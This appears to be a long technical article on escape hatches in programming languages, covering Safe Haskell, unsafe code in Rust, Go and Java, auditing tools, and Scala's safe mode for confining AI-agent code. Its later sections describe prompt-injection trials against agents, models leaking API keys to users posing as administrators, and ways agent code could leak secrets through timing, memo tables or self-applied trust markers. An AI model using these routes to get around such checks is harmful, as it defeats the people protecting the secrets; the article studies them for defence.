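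Few people replied that they used Safe Haskell. Felgenhauer thought the replies were not wholly representative, and mentioned a project that used it to confine programs written in a small special-purpose language. Oleg Grenrus complained that Safe Haskell needed the cooperation of every library maintainer but had barely any users. He asked how much longer the community had to run this "academic experiment".

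By the end of the month, however, Eisenberg had changed his mind. He now thought that proper security needs a structure like this, in which an author has to trust only a few packages, such as ByteString, and the compiler checks the rest. If GHC's developers removed Safe Haskell, its successor would probably need a very similar trust system. Removal would also take a lot of work, since the community would have to agree on a method and library authors would have to change their code.

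He suggested dropping automatic inference instead. Every module would be `Unsafe` by default, and an author could declare a whole package `Safe` with one setting. This would have removed much of the complexity in GHC and the kind of gap that made Generalised Newtype Deriving unsafe again. But safe code could no longer import a harmless library whose author had not declared it safe. Allowing such imports was one of the main advantages of the 2012 design.

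### The 2022 debate

Hécate reopened the question in December 2022. She noted that Haskell's rules for version numbers do not mention safety classes, so maintainers disagreed about whether making a module `Unsafe` was a breaking change. She called the existing situation "terrible" and saw two acceptable alternatives. GHC could deprecate Safe Haskell and keep only a way to restrict `IO`, or the community could pay for the work needed to fix Safe Haskell.

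However, restricting `IO` is hard to separate from the rest of Safe Haskell. `RIO` limits what a plugin can do only if no cast can turn an `IO` action into an `RIO` action, and Hécate proposed to give up the strict type safety that prevents such casts.

In a discussion of the same name on Haskell's forum, several participants argued that operating-system sandboxes already solve the problem of untrusted code for any language. Two of them had run students' programs. One had handled `unsafePerformIO` easily by searching the code for its name, but had more trouble with infinite loops that never allocate memory, because GHC's timeouts could not always interrupt them. Safe Haskell's designers had acknowledged this limitation, and they knew no remedy for code that uses too much time or memory except setting limits on the whole process. The other participant did not consider a partial solution to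 untrusted code to be a solution.

However, a sandbox around the whole process cannot distinguish the plugin from the application. If the application needs to read the accounts file, the sandbox must allow it, and a plugin in the same process gets the same access. The usual solution is to run the plugin in a separate process. One participant considered this far more work than giving users a Haskell library and its documentation, because someone has to set up the isolation and build an interface across it.

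That participant still doubted that Safe Haskell was necessary, because a platform could compile its users' modules with access to only one package of carefully chosen functions. Terei and colleagues had considered controlling imports with a list and decided that it would add complexity for little benefit. A list would also be insufficient by itself, because foreign imports are part of the language and don't require a library module. The platform would have to forbid foreign imports too, and so would begin to define its own safe subset.

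One participant called Safe Haskell a net negative for the community and wanted GHC to remove it after the usual three releases' notice. Another wanted to try repairing it first, then to reuse its parts in a replacement, and to remove it only if both failed. On the developers' mailing list, Chris Smith recalled a parable whose moral is that people should not change a rule until they understand why it was made.

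### Where it stands in 2026

GHC's developers have kept Safe Haskell, and as of September 2026 GHC's manual does not mark it as deprecated. Programmers who find the checks a nuisance can turn them off with `-fno-safe-haskell`, a flag that mpickering requested in *Implement a flag which disables safe Haskell* (2018).

The developers also continue to work on Safe Haskell. In September 2025, they changed how GHC loads information about other modules when it checks safe imports. In May 2026, *Turn `Trustworthy` into `Safe` in `base` where possible* (Jeltsch, 2026) reclassified five modules of the `base` package, including the one for handling exceptions. One of the five had contained a comment that it could not be `Safe`. GHC now checks the code in these modules instead of relying on their authors' claim that it is safe.

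## How many escape hatches real languages have

The number of escape hatches in a language depends on what one counts. Rust has one keyword for bypassing its memory rules, `unsafe`, which permits eight kinds of operation. Its standard library contains 516 public functions that a program can call only by using `unsafe`, according to *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025). More than 20,000 packages in Rust's public repository use the keyword, and many others depend on those packages.

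These counts are useful for different purposes. Someone designing a safe subset needs to know the kinds of hatch, because the subset has to forbid each one. The number of unsafe functions shows how many sets of written conditions programmers may have to follow. Someone about to run a program needs to know how many of its packages use a hatch, because they will have to trust or review those packages.

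### Kinds of hatch in seven languages

The table below covers features of each language and its standard tools. A family of similar functions counts as one hatch. Foreign calls count as named hatches because the compiler accepts their declared types without checking them. The table leaves out soundness bugs and outside routes.

| Language | Named hatches | Ordinary features that act as hatches | Switch that forbids them |
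|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell (GHC) | `unsafePerformIO` and its relatives; `unsafeCoerce`; foreign imports; the internals of `IO` | Template Haskell; Generalised Newtype Deriving | `-XSafe`, with `-fpackage-trust` |
| Scala 3 | `asInstanceOf`; `@uncheckedVariance`; `unsafeAssumePure` | Java reflection and serialization | Safe mode (experimental) |
| Rust | `unsafe` | Macros that add a deserializer to a type | `forbid(unsafe_code)`, for a package's own source |
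| Java | `setAccessible`; native code; agents; `sun.misc.Unsafe` | Serialization; `finalize()` | No compiler switch; some options when the program starts |
| Go | The `unsafe` package; C code; assembly; `go:linkname` | Data races | `CGO_ENABLED=0`, for C code only |
| OCaml | `Obj.magic`; `external` declarations; functions such as `Array.unsafe_get` | `Marshal` | None |
| Flix | `unchecked_cast`; calls to Java | Java reflection and serialization, through those calls | Restricted trust levels for dependencies |

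By this rule, each language has one to four named hatches. Rust has the fewest only because it puts eight operations under one keyword. Scala and Flix run on the Java virtual machine, so code that can call Java freely also has the hatches in Java's row.

Of the seven languages, only Haskell, Flix and Scala with capture checking have effect or capability types that an escape hatch can falsify. In the other four, escape hatches can violate memory safety or encapsulation.

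Go's data races are unusual because the programmer writes nothing that looks dangerous. A Go interface variable holds a value and a description of its type. If one thread replaces the contents while another reads them, the second thread may get the description of one value and the data of another. Google's *Caveats*, part of the documentation for an auditing tool described below, warns that such races can produce arbitrary behaviour without the `unsafe` package.

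The switches also differ in how much they cover. Haskell's two flags check a whole chain of imports, whereas Rust's ban applies only within a package. With Java's options, a program throws an exception when it tries to use a hatch at run time. JDK 24 began warning by default about use of the memory-access methods of `sun.misc.Unsafe`, according to OpenJDK's *Implement JEP 498*. Under OpenJDK's *JEP 471*, these methods were to throw exceptions by default in JDK 26 or later, and then be removed.

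### Unsafe functions in standard libraries

Even for one library, the number of unsafe functions depends on the counting rule. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Is UNSAFE an Achilles' Heel?*, counted 416 in version 1.70 of Rust's standard library. Of these, 127 were versions of 11 functions for different number types, and counting each group once leaves 300. For version 1.75, Cui and colleagues counted 438. The 2025 figure of 516 excludes most of the compiler's built-in functions but follows slightly different rules, so the totals of 416, 438 and 516 don't show how fast the library is gaining unsafe functions.

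A library with few unsafe operations can be as dangerous as one with many. `sun.misc.Unsafe` had 120 public methods in 2015, according to *Use at Your Own Risk* (Mastrangelo, Ponzanelli and colleagues). Go's `unsafe` package had only three functions and one type in 2019, according to *Breaking Type Safety in Go* (Costa, Mujahid and colleagues, 2020). That type, `Pointer`, is enough to read and write arbitrary memory.

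### How many packages use them

The most recent large scan, described in *UnsafeChecker* (2026), used a tool to look for misused hatches in more than 100,000 Rust packages within two days. The tool raised too many alarms to check them all, so the researchers drew a random sample of about 10,000 packages and confirmed 114 bugs in 83 of them, less than 1% of the sample. The true share of affected packages is probably higher, since the tool detects only the patterns it was designed to find. Some of the confirmed bugs, such as memory leaks, do not break memory safety by themselves.

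Use of escape hatches is far more common than confirmed misuse. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* counted packages that contained the `unsafe` keyword in May 2024. Cui, Xu and colleagues searched the text of every package in January 2023 without compiling any. For *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (2020), Evans, Campbell and Soffa compiled their sample and followed its dependencies.

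Costa and colleagues parsed the source code of popular Go projects. *Uncovering the Hidden Dangers* (2020) examined a smaller group of more popular Go projects and their dependencies. Mastrangelo and colleagues searched compiled Java libraries for calls to `sun.misc.Unsafe`.

| Hatch | Date | Sample | Direct use | Use counting dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, `unsafe` | May 2024 | About 127,000 packages | 19% (24,362) | Not given |
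| Rust, `unsafe` | January 2023 | 103,516 packages | 21% (21,506) | Not given |
| Rust, `unsafe` | September 2018 | 15,097 packages | 29% | 73% |
| Go, `unsafe` | 2020 | 343 popular projects | 38% | 91% (dependencies alone) |
| Go, `unsafe` | October 2019 | 2,438 popular projects | 24% | Not given |
| Java, `sun.misc.Unsafe` | Mid-2015 | 86,479 libraries | 1% | 25% |

The Rust Foundation also found that 34% of packages directly call a function in another package that uses `unsafe`. All the figures that count dependencies treat the standard library as trusted. If they did not, nearly every program would count as using a hatch.

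The share of Rust packages that use `unsafe` directly appears to have fallen by a third since 2018, but the studies used different methods. Evans and colleagues also compared the most downloaded packages at two dates ten months apart. More than 80% had the same number of unsafe blocks at both dates, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. The lower share in later studies is therefore probably due more to new packages and different methods than to package authors removing unsafe code. Reid's *How do programmers use unsafe Rust?* summarises another early study, which covered over 31,000 packages and found no `unsafe` in 75% of them.

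Widely used packages are more likely to use escape hatches. In the 2018 sample, 52.5% of the most downloaded Rust packages used `unsafe` directly. In Java, the share was about 3% among the 1,000 libraries with the most dependents, three times the overall figure. Developers of popular libraries often use hatches for speed or access to the operating system. *Uncovering the Hidden Dangers* examined 1,000 uses of Go's `unsafe` package outside the standard library and classed 58% as attempts to improve efficiency.

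The Java figures are the least certain. Only 47,127 of the libraries listed their dependencies, and 45% of those depended on `sun.misc.Unsafe` directly or indirectly. The researchers could not detect calls made through reflection, so they probably missed some direct use. But they may have overcounted indirect use, since a library can list a dependency it no longer needs.

A package can also depend on code that contains a hatch without ever calling the hatch. Evans and colleagues traced which functions each Rust package could call. They found that 46% to 55% of packages had at least one function that might run unsafe code, while 73% had unsafe code in the package or its dependencies. The range comes from calls whose targets the researchers could not determine. They treated all of these targets as safe for the lower figure and as unsafe for the higher one.

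Indirect use matters when confining untrusted code because safe code can trigger mistakes in a library. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* reports 225 instances of undefined behaviour from audits of 16 Rust packages. The researchers could trigger 202 of them from a test program with no unsafe code. If a server had banned `unsafe` in plugins but offered them these packages, the plugins could still have triggered those bugs.

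### Twenty dependencies

A simple calculation shows why so few programs avoid hatches entirely. Suppose a fraction p of packages use a hatch, and a program has n dependencies that are independent of one another. Each dependency has a probability of 1 − p of containing no hatch. The probability that none of the dependencies contains one is therefore:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, roughly the recent figure for Rust, and n = 20, the probability that no dependency uses a hatch is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012 (one program in 87). Halving the fraction of packages that use one, to 0.1, would raise the probability only to 0.12.

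Real dependencies are not independent, so the formula greatly underestimates how many packages avoid `unsafe` entirely. The packages that Evans and colleagues studied had 12 dependencies on average, and 29.4% of all packages used `unsafe`. For a package with exactly 12 dependencies, the formula gives a probability of 0.706¹³, or about 1%, that neither it nor any dependency uses `unsafe`. The actual share was 27%.

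Part of the gap comes from using an average. Many packages have few or no dependencies, and these are much more likely to be free of escape hatches. Related packages also tend to appear together, so a program that connects to a C library may bring in several packages that use `unsafe`, while one that only formats text may bring in none.

Programs also share dependencies. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) describes a package on which more than 16,000 others depended, directly or indirectly. For two months that package relied on 11 additional packages, so all its dependents relied on them too. If one of the 11 had contained an escape hatch, thousands of packages would have gained it at once without any change to their own code.

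*Uncovering the Hidden Dangers* found that only 5.5% of the imported Go packages it studied used `unsafe`, but 91% of the projects depended on at least one of them. On average, these packages were three steps down the chain of imports, where a developer who checked only direct dependencies would not see them.

Shared dependencies also reduce the amount of review needed. Once reviewers have checked a widely used package, every program that uses the same version benefits, but a mistake in that package also affects all those programs.

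### Capslock and what it misses

Developers need tools to find hatches this far down. Google (2023) released one for Go called Capslock, which works roughly as follows:

1. It starts with a list of standard library functions that perform privileged operations, such as opening files or network connections.
2. It works out which functions in a program and its dependencies may call one another.
3. It reports every function that can reach a privileged operation, along with the chain of calls that leads there.

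Google calls these privileged operations "capabilities", but code doesn't need to hold a special value to perform them. Capslock only reports which operations code could perform and does not prevent them.

deps.dev, a website about open-source packages, publishes Capslock's results. For one Go module, it lists no direct uses of unsafe pointers but 10 indirect ones. It lists 15 direct uses of reflection and 119 indirect ones. Capslock could not analyse another 151 calls, 142 of them in dependencies.

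Capslock reports some capabilities that a program never uses. If a function opens a file only when its argument is `true`, Capslock assigns file access to every caller, including those that always pass `false`. This is cautious, but developers can miss a real warning in a long list of harmless ones. Google therefore also suggests using Capslock to watch for changes. A text-formatting library that gains network access in a new version deserves attention, even if the developer has never reviewed the rest of its report.

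Capslock cannot follow C code, assembly, programs the code starts, or some uses of reflection. In these cases it reports that the code uses the feature, so a reviewer knows the analysis stops there. Data races are more serious because Capslock gives no warning about them. A hostile author could use one to call a function that does not appear in the report.

A tool also has to examine the code that will end up in the program. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) describes a malicious package that imitated BoltDB, a Go database library, and let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. After Go's download service stored a copy, the attacker changed the public repository to point to harmless code. Developers kept downloading the malicious copy for years, while anyone who inspected the repository saw the harmless code. Google recommends running Capslock from inside the project,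 where it reads the same source code that Go's build tool uses.

GoLeash instead monitors the program while it runs. Whenever the program makes a system call, GoLeash examines the call stack to find the package responsible, then checks whether that package has made such calls before. In tests on five large projects, it identified 98% of the malicious packages that the researchers had inserted, compared with 32% for a monitor that treated each program as a unit.

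This can catch behaviour that Capslock cannot trace, including behaviour in C code. However, GoLeash assumes that a malicious package cannot tamper with the record of active calls. C code and unsafe pointers can overwrite that record because it is stored in the process's memory, so an attacker who knew about GoLeash might be able to make another package appear responsible.

### cargo-geiger and Java's tools

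Rust's *cargo-geiger* counts unsafe code in a package and its dependencies. It sorts packages into three groups: those with unsafe code, those without any, and those that also forbid it in their source. According to its documentation, it does not detect unsafe code inside macros and probably misses code that build scripts generate. It could therefore report no unsafe code in a package whose macros contain a `transmute`. It also would not report a safe function that deletes a file, since it looks only for unsafe code.

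The totals are a poor way to compare two packages. *Crustify* (2026) compared two Rust libraries of similar size that wrap the same C library, libgit2. AI agents had generated the first, and the second was the established package git2-rs:

| Measure | Generated library | git2-rs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe expressions, according to cargo-geiger | 6,448 | 3,336 |
| Unsafe blocks | 2,097 | 1,004 |
| Lines inside unsafe blocks | 2,911 | 3,497 |
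| Blocks with several unsafe operations | 0 | 400 |

The generated library looks about twice as dangerous by the first two measures and somewhat safer by the last two. Its rules require a separate block for each unsafe operation, which makes each operation easier to review but increases the number of blocks. Judging packages by their number of blocks would discourage this practice. The tools disagreed even on the number of unsafe functions in the generated library, where cargo-geiger found 156 and *Crustify*'s own tool found 166.

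Java developers can find uses of `sun.misc.Unsafe` through compiler warnings or by recording a running program (Inside Java, 2025). A recording covers only the code that ran, so it may miss an escape hatch in a rarely used feature. For native code, nipafx's *JDK 24 Prepares Restricted Native Access* describes `jnativescan`, which searches a program's libraries for native methods without running them. Developers can also set the relevant Java options to `deny` and see what fails, but this too reveals only the hatches their tests reach.

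### Bugs that nobody has found

All these tools search for a marker such as a keyword, a function name or a call, and an unknown soundness bug has none. The Rust function that makes a short-lived reference last forever contains no `unsafe` keyword, so cargo-geiger would count it as safe code. People can search for that pattern only because a programmer reported the bug.

The number of known bugs depends on how hard people have looked. Lean had fewer known soundness bugs before people began searching for them with AI, but it was no safer then.

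The overlap between two searches can give a rough estimate of how many bugs remain. If each search finds 10 bugs and 5 are the same, the usual estimate is 10 × 10 / 5, or 20 in total. The searches have found 15 different bugs, which leaves about 5 undiscovered. But the calculation assumes that every bug is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. If both searches use the same method, they will tend to find the same bugs, so the estimate will be too low.

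## Scala's safe mode for code written by agents

Capslock and cargo-geiger report escape hatches that a program already contains. Scala's safe mode makes the compiler reject escape hatches and calls to unapproved libraries. *Safe Mode*, its reference page, recommends it for code that AI agents write and for other untrusted code that nobody reviews. Safe mode builds on capture checking, which lists capabilities in types.

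### Reading a capture type

In capture checking, `T^{x}` is the type of a `T` that may use the capability `x`. Odersky and colleagues illustrate this with a logger that writes to a file:

```scala
val out = File("~/some/bits")
val log: Logger^{out} = Logger(out)
```

The type `Logger^{out}` means that the logger may use the file `out`. A plain `Logger` holds no capabilities, and a `Logger^` may hold any. The braces set an upper limit on the capabilities a logger may hold, so the compiler accepts a plain `Logger` where a program expects a `Logger^{out}`, but not the reverse.

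Function types work the same way, with two kinds of arrow:

| Type | Capabilities the function may hold |
|---|---|
| `Int -> Int` | None |
| `Int ->{log} Int` | `log` |
| `Int => Int` | Any |

Most existing Scala code uses the ordinary arrow, `=>`, which places no limit on effects. A library can use the pure arrow, `->`, to accept only functions that hold no capabilities. Odersky and colleagues do this in `Classified`, a wrapper for secret data:

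```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The function passed to `map` can compute with the secret but cannot print it or send it anywhere, and `map` wraps the result again. An ordinary sandbox cannot enforce this restriction. If an agent is allowed to read a private file and to send text to a cloud-hosted model, the sandbox cannot stop it from sending the file's contents to the model.

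### The six restrictions

`Classified` protects a secret only if functions with a pure arrow really hold no capabilities. A programmer turns on safe mode with `import language.experimental.safe`, and the compiler then applies six restrictions:

1. Safe code cannot use unchecked casts or pattern matches, which can make a type forget a capability. A pattern match could do so by testing whether a value is a `() -> String`, because a function that holds `fs` would also pass that test.
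2. It cannot use the `caps.unsafe` module, which contains the capture checker's own escape hatches. One of them, `unsafeAssumePure`, relabels a value as holding no capabilities.
3. It cannot use `@unchecked` or its variants, which turn off individual checks. Without this rule, code could use `@uncheckedVariance` in place of a forbidden cast.
4. It cannot use reflection at run time, which also discards the capabilities in a type.
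5. The compiler must run with capture checking on, including the tracking of changes to variables. Otherwise a supposedly pure function could copy a secret into an outside variable for other code to read. The version in Odersky and colleagues' paper also requires explicit nulls, which stop code from using `null` where a type does not allow it. That should make it harder to write programs like Amin and Tate's, which used `null` as false evidence about types.
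6. It can use global objects and functions only if their authors implemented them safely. Scala's usual `println` has no capability in its type, so a function that called it would otherwise look pure.

For the last rule, the compiler has a built-in list of standard library classes that it assumes are safe. The list covers a few basic Java classes, such as `String`, and the `scala` package except for its global print functions. It includes Java's `Class`, but not the methods that perform reflection.

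A list of permitted libraries avoids one weakness of Safe Haskell, where a dangerous extension stayed available until someone forbade it. But safe mode still bans language features by name, so a new Scala feature could cause the same problem. A permitted package may also contain something dangerous. NewReleases' *github scala/scala3 3.8.4-RC2*, a copy of the release notes, lists a change that made safe mode reject the mutable cells in `scala.runtime`. The compiler normally uses these cells to implement variables, but if agent code could create one directly, a function might store a secret in it without the capture checker detecting it.

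Libraries also need accurate capture types before safe code can use them. In *What's in the Box*, Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025) converted Scala's collections library by changing less than 5% of its roughly 30,000 lines.

### @assumeSafe and the memo table

Some useful libraries need an escape hatch internally. Their authors can mark them with `@assumeSafe`, a trust marker that works much like `Trustworthy` in Safe Haskell. The compiler then lets safe code call the library without applying the six restrictions to the library itself. The reference page gives a memo table as an example, shown here with different names:

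```scala
@assumeSafe
class MemoTable[K, V](compute: K -> V) {
  @untrackedCaptures
  private val results = HashMap[K, V]()

  def apply(key: K): V =
    results.getOrElseUpdate(key, compute(key))
}
```

`apply` calls `compute` only if the table has no result for `key` yet. Storing the new result changes the table, but the `@untrackedCaptures` annotation from `caps.unsafe` makes the checker ignore the change.

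The author must then verify that the table holds only results of earlier calls and that `compute` always returns the same result for the same argument, because the compiler checks neither. The pure arrow helps with the second condition, since it prevents `compute` from reading a file or a clock through a capability.

These conditions are not enough if an agent can define its own key type. Suppose `secret` is a `Classified[String]`, and the agent writes:

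```scala
class Key(val text: String):
  override def equals(other: Any) = true
  override def hashCode = 0

val memo = MemoTable[Key, String](k => k.text)
secret.map(s => memo(Key(s)))
memo(Key(""))
```

The function passed to `map` stores the secret in the table. The last line looks up a different key, but `equals` treats all keys as the same, so the table should return the secret as an ordinary string, even though every stored value came from an earlier call and the function `k => k.text` is pure. As with memo tables in Haskell, the author also has to check that the table returns a result only for the argument that produced it, or limit which key types callers may use.

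The reference page's other example is a mailer that asks the user for confirmation before it sends a message. Its effect is meant to be visible, unlike the memo table's. As written, its type lists no capability, so the checker would apparently let a function passed to `map` email a secret, with the user's confirmation as the only protection. The mailer's author can prevent this by making it require a capability.

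`@rejectSafe`, the opposite of `@assumeSafe`, hides a member of an otherwise approved library from safe code. For instance, if `MemoTable` had a method that listed its stored results, the author could keep it for debugging but stop agents from calling it.

An agent must not be able to apply `@assumeSafe` to its own code. Otherwise, it could put a call to `println` in a module, mark the module as safe, and call it from a function that looked pure. The marker is useful only if someone other than the agent has checked the code. NewReleases' *github scala/scala3 3.8.3-RC2* lists the ban on using the marker in safe mode as a separate change in the release candidate that added safe mode. The agent's operator still has to choose libraries carefully, because a dishonest library author can also apply the marker.

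### One snippet's path through TACIT

Odersky and colleagues built a server called TACIT that runs agents' Scala code in safe mode. Agents connect to it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents tools, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use it without modification. TACIT's trusted code includes the Scala compiler, the runtime, and a reusable library of about 1,000 lines. The server treats the cloud-hosted model behind the agent as a possible attacker.

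Suppose an agent submits this snippet, adapted from one in the experiments:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/secrets") {
  val key = readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")
  key.map { k => println(s"GitHub API key: $k") }
}
```

1. The agent sends the snippet as text in a tool call. The server makes TACIT's library available to it and passes it to the compiler.
2. `println` here is TACIT's own version, which requires a capability called `IOCapability`. Scala passes this capability automatically, so the agent does not write it, but the compiler records it in the function's type.
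3. The compiler reports that it found a function of type `String ->{x$1} Unit` where `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The name `x$1` stands for the automatically passed capability.
4. The server returns the error to the agent. None of the snippet runs, so it doesn't even read the file.

The agent can use the error message to correct its code. If it only needs to check the length of the key, it can submit this instead:

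```scala
val length = requestFileSystem("/secrets") {
  readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt").map(k => k.length)
}
println(length)
```

This version compiles because finding the length of a string needs no capability. TACIT runs it in an interactive Scala session. `requestFileSystem` gives the code access to one folder, throws an exception if the code asks for a path outside it, and withdraws the access when the block ends. The result is a `Classified[Int]`. When the code prints it, the agent receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the number.

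Agents often need to do more with a secret document than measure it. TACIT's `chat` function sends a classified text to a separate model that the operator trusts, such as one on the user's own machine, and returns a classified answer. The agent can have a contract summarised for the user without seeing the contract or the summary. The operator must ensure that the trusted model does not retain the text afterwards, because the types cannot.

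### What safe mode leaves open

Safe code can still throw exceptions, and an exception can carry information. A function passed to `map` might throw one with the secret as its message. Scala's designers decided not to track exceptions in types, because almost any code can cause one by dividing by zero or running out of memory. They contain exceptions at run time instead. The application wraps its call to untrusted code in `Try`, which turns an exception into an ordinary value, and TACIT removes the message and stack trace of any exception thrown inside `map`. Scala also implements early returns and breaks as exceptions, so the same approach covers them.

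Neither safe mode nor TACIT prevents leaks through timing. A pure function can take longer when a chosen bit of the secret is 1, and the agent can measure how long its snippet took. Odersky and colleagues describe this as leaking a single bit, but an agent can submit many snippets. A 20-byte key has 160 bits, so 160 snippets could reveal all of it if the timings were clear enough.

External commands can still bypass safe mode's checks, even when only listed commands are permitted. Odersky and colleagues give `git diff` and `sbt` as examples of safe commands, but `sbt`, a build tool for Scala, runs the project's build file, which is Scala code that safe mode does not check. For security-critical uses, the paper recommends adding a sandbox.

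Safe mode also does not restrict the source of the capabilities that an application passes to the agent. The rule about libraries covers only global classes and objects, so an application can pass in an object from an unsafe module, and the agent can call its public methods. For example, if an object passed in for writing a report has a forgotten method that returns a database connection, the agent can use the database too. The application's author has to prevent this by passing in objects that offer only what the agent needs.

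### Testing TACIT against attacks

To test whether TACIT prevents leaks, Odersky and colleagues put API keys, a database and confidential documents in the secrets folder of a sample Scala project. They tested two cloud-hosted models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, running each through 131 trials in a mode where TACIT wrapped the secrets in `Classified` and another 131 in a mode where the secrets were ordinary strings.

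In 120 of the trials, the agent had a legitimate task, such as summarising an incident report, but came across planted instructions to reveal secrets. The researchers combined 12 tasks with 10 sets of planted instructions, including fake error messages and ready-made Scala code. In the other 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets, either openly or while posing as someone like a system administrator.

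| Trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output | With `Classified` | With ordinary strings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% |

With ordinary strings, Claude leaked secrets in two trials, both after a user posed as someone with authority. MiniMax leaked them in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them, and in three others. The types made the most difference for MiniMax, which was easier to persuade.

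The trials tested fixed attacks on the models and did not search for programs that the compiler wrongly accepts. Such programs probably exist, since a Scala user found one by accident while using variable-length arguments. The researchers looked for secrets only in the agent's output, so they would have missed a leak through timing.

Xu and colleagues proved soundness for a small model of capture checking and checked the proof in Lean, which is some evidence that the design is sound. They developed the model partly because earlier attempts to describe capabilities inside collections had several soundness problems. The proof does not cover Scala's compiler or safe mode's rules, and Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own soundness argument.

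Claude completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with `Classified` and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Separate tests compared writing safe Scala with making ordinary tool calls. Writing safe Scala raised three models' scores on simulated customer service by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, but lowered MiniMax's score on fixing software bugs from 43.3% to 41.7%.

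### LACUNA

A later system from the same group uses Scala's compiler in a different way. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, let a program ask a model for code while it is running:

```scala
val xs = List(4, 7, 10, 13)
val primes: List[Int] = agent("keep only the primes in xs")
```

When the program reaches the call to `agent`, the model receives the task, the surrounding code and the expected type, here a list of integers. It writes a piece of Scala, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had written it there. If the check fails, the model receives the errors and tries again. A rejected snippet has no effect. For example, if its first line reduces an account balance and its last line has a type error, the balance stays the same.

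The new code can use any variable or function, including capabilities, that is available where the program calls `agent`, so a developer controls what the model can do by choosing where to place the call. A program can also call `agent` inside `Classified.map`, using a trusted local model. That model can read the secret before writing the code, but the compiler still requires the code to be pure.

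By default, LACUNA leaves open some escape hatches that TACIT closes. Capture checking and safe mode are both optional. Zhao and colleagues recommend safe mode because code can otherwise use reflection or start other programs without holding a capability. They advise developers who leave it off to treat the model's code like any other untrusted code. Unchecked casts are a third hatch, since they can remove a capability from a type even with capture checking on. Developers who turn on safe mode may have to change how their agents report progress, because safe mode rejects plain `println`, which LACUNA normally allows.

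The group tested both systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, office work, messaging and travel, with attacks planted in the data that agents read. Of about 1,900 attacks on each system, one succeeded against TACIT and eight against LACUNA. In the TACIT case, an agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended a different one, and the benchmark counted the mention as a successful attack. Zhao and colleagues note that LACUNA cannot stop an attacker who gets a model to misuse a capability its task requires. For example, a model with permission to send email can write code that sends the wrong email, and the compiler will correctly accept it.

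### Status in 2026

Safe mode first appeared as an experimental feature in Scala 3.8.3 (Mazur, *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*). It is still experimental in Scala 3.9, the new long-term support version. Mazur's *Scala 3.9 LTS released!* names only one newly stable language feature, which concerns automatic conversions between types. Capture checking is also still experimental, although Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* calls tracked capabilities "the most important new feature of Scala".

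The rules can still change, and Scala's developers expect to revise the list of permitted library classes as they gain experience. NewReleases' *github scala/scala3 3.9.0-RC1* shows one such revision, which added two common exception classes. Each addition lets agents use more of the library, but the developers have to judge correctly whether the added class is safe.

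## Whether an AI agent must be denied every escape hatch

Scala's safe mode keeps escape hatches out of the code that agents write, while some Rust projects have let agents write thousands of unsafe blocks. The case for denying agents every hatch has four premises:

1. One hatch can void the types' promise for the whole program.
2. Agents write more code than people review.
3. Text that an attacker plants can steer an agent, so its code deserves the same suspicion as a hostile author's.
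4. An agent that can write a trust marker can vouch for its own code.

All four premises are at least partly true. They justify denying escape hatches to an agent whose code runs without review. But some agents are assigned to write escape hatches, and the premises don't show that nobody can check that work.

### One hatch and the whole program

A hostile author who can use `unsafePerformIO` or `transmute` even once can build a cast or forge a capability. Limiting each program to, say, five escape hatches would therefore not protect against such an author.

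But nearly every program already uses libraries that contain hatches, and its types can still be reliable. RustBelt showed that a library can use unsafe code internally and still have an interface that no safe caller can misuse. The premise therefore applies only to hatches that untrusted code can write or reach. An agent could still write a hatch for a library, as long as someone else checks it before other code relies on it.

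### How much agent code people review

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, is an extreme case. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate 535,496 lines of the systems language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner checked their output for problems, but the final change added more than a million lines, so he relied mainly on tests and on other copies of Claude as reviewers.

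Ordinary projects show a smaller gap. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review. Of those, 58% were reviewed only by AI, 34% by both AI and people, and 8% only by people, so a person left a recorded review on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. Some maintainers may have read the others without commenting. Among people's own pull requests that had a recorded review, 53% were reviewed only by AI.

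The number of agents one person runs may matter more than whether AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found no difference in review rates between AI and non-AI code after weighting contributors equally. But the review rate fell below 30% among people who merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter.

Less supervision is also associated with more security flaws. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied real users' sessions with coding agents, found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases. In commits written almost entirely by agents, an automated scanner found vulnerabilities at 3.8 times the rate it found in human-only commits.

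However, a reviewer who checks only the hatches has much less to read. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, and a text search can find them all. Even so, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 blocks, which would take one person about 28 working weeks to review at five minutes each. Five minutes is probably too little, because the safety of an unsafe block can depend on the rest of its module. Reviewing every hatch is therefore realistic only when an agent writes few of them.

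### Treating the agent as an attacker

Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that leading models resist many planted instructions, but they cite attacks that succeeded against real products. In one, a researcher extracted a user's data. In another, a security company used a malicious code repository to run commands without the user noticing. Zhao and colleagues think untrusted text in the prompt will unavoidably influence a model, so they try to limit what the model's code can do afterwards.

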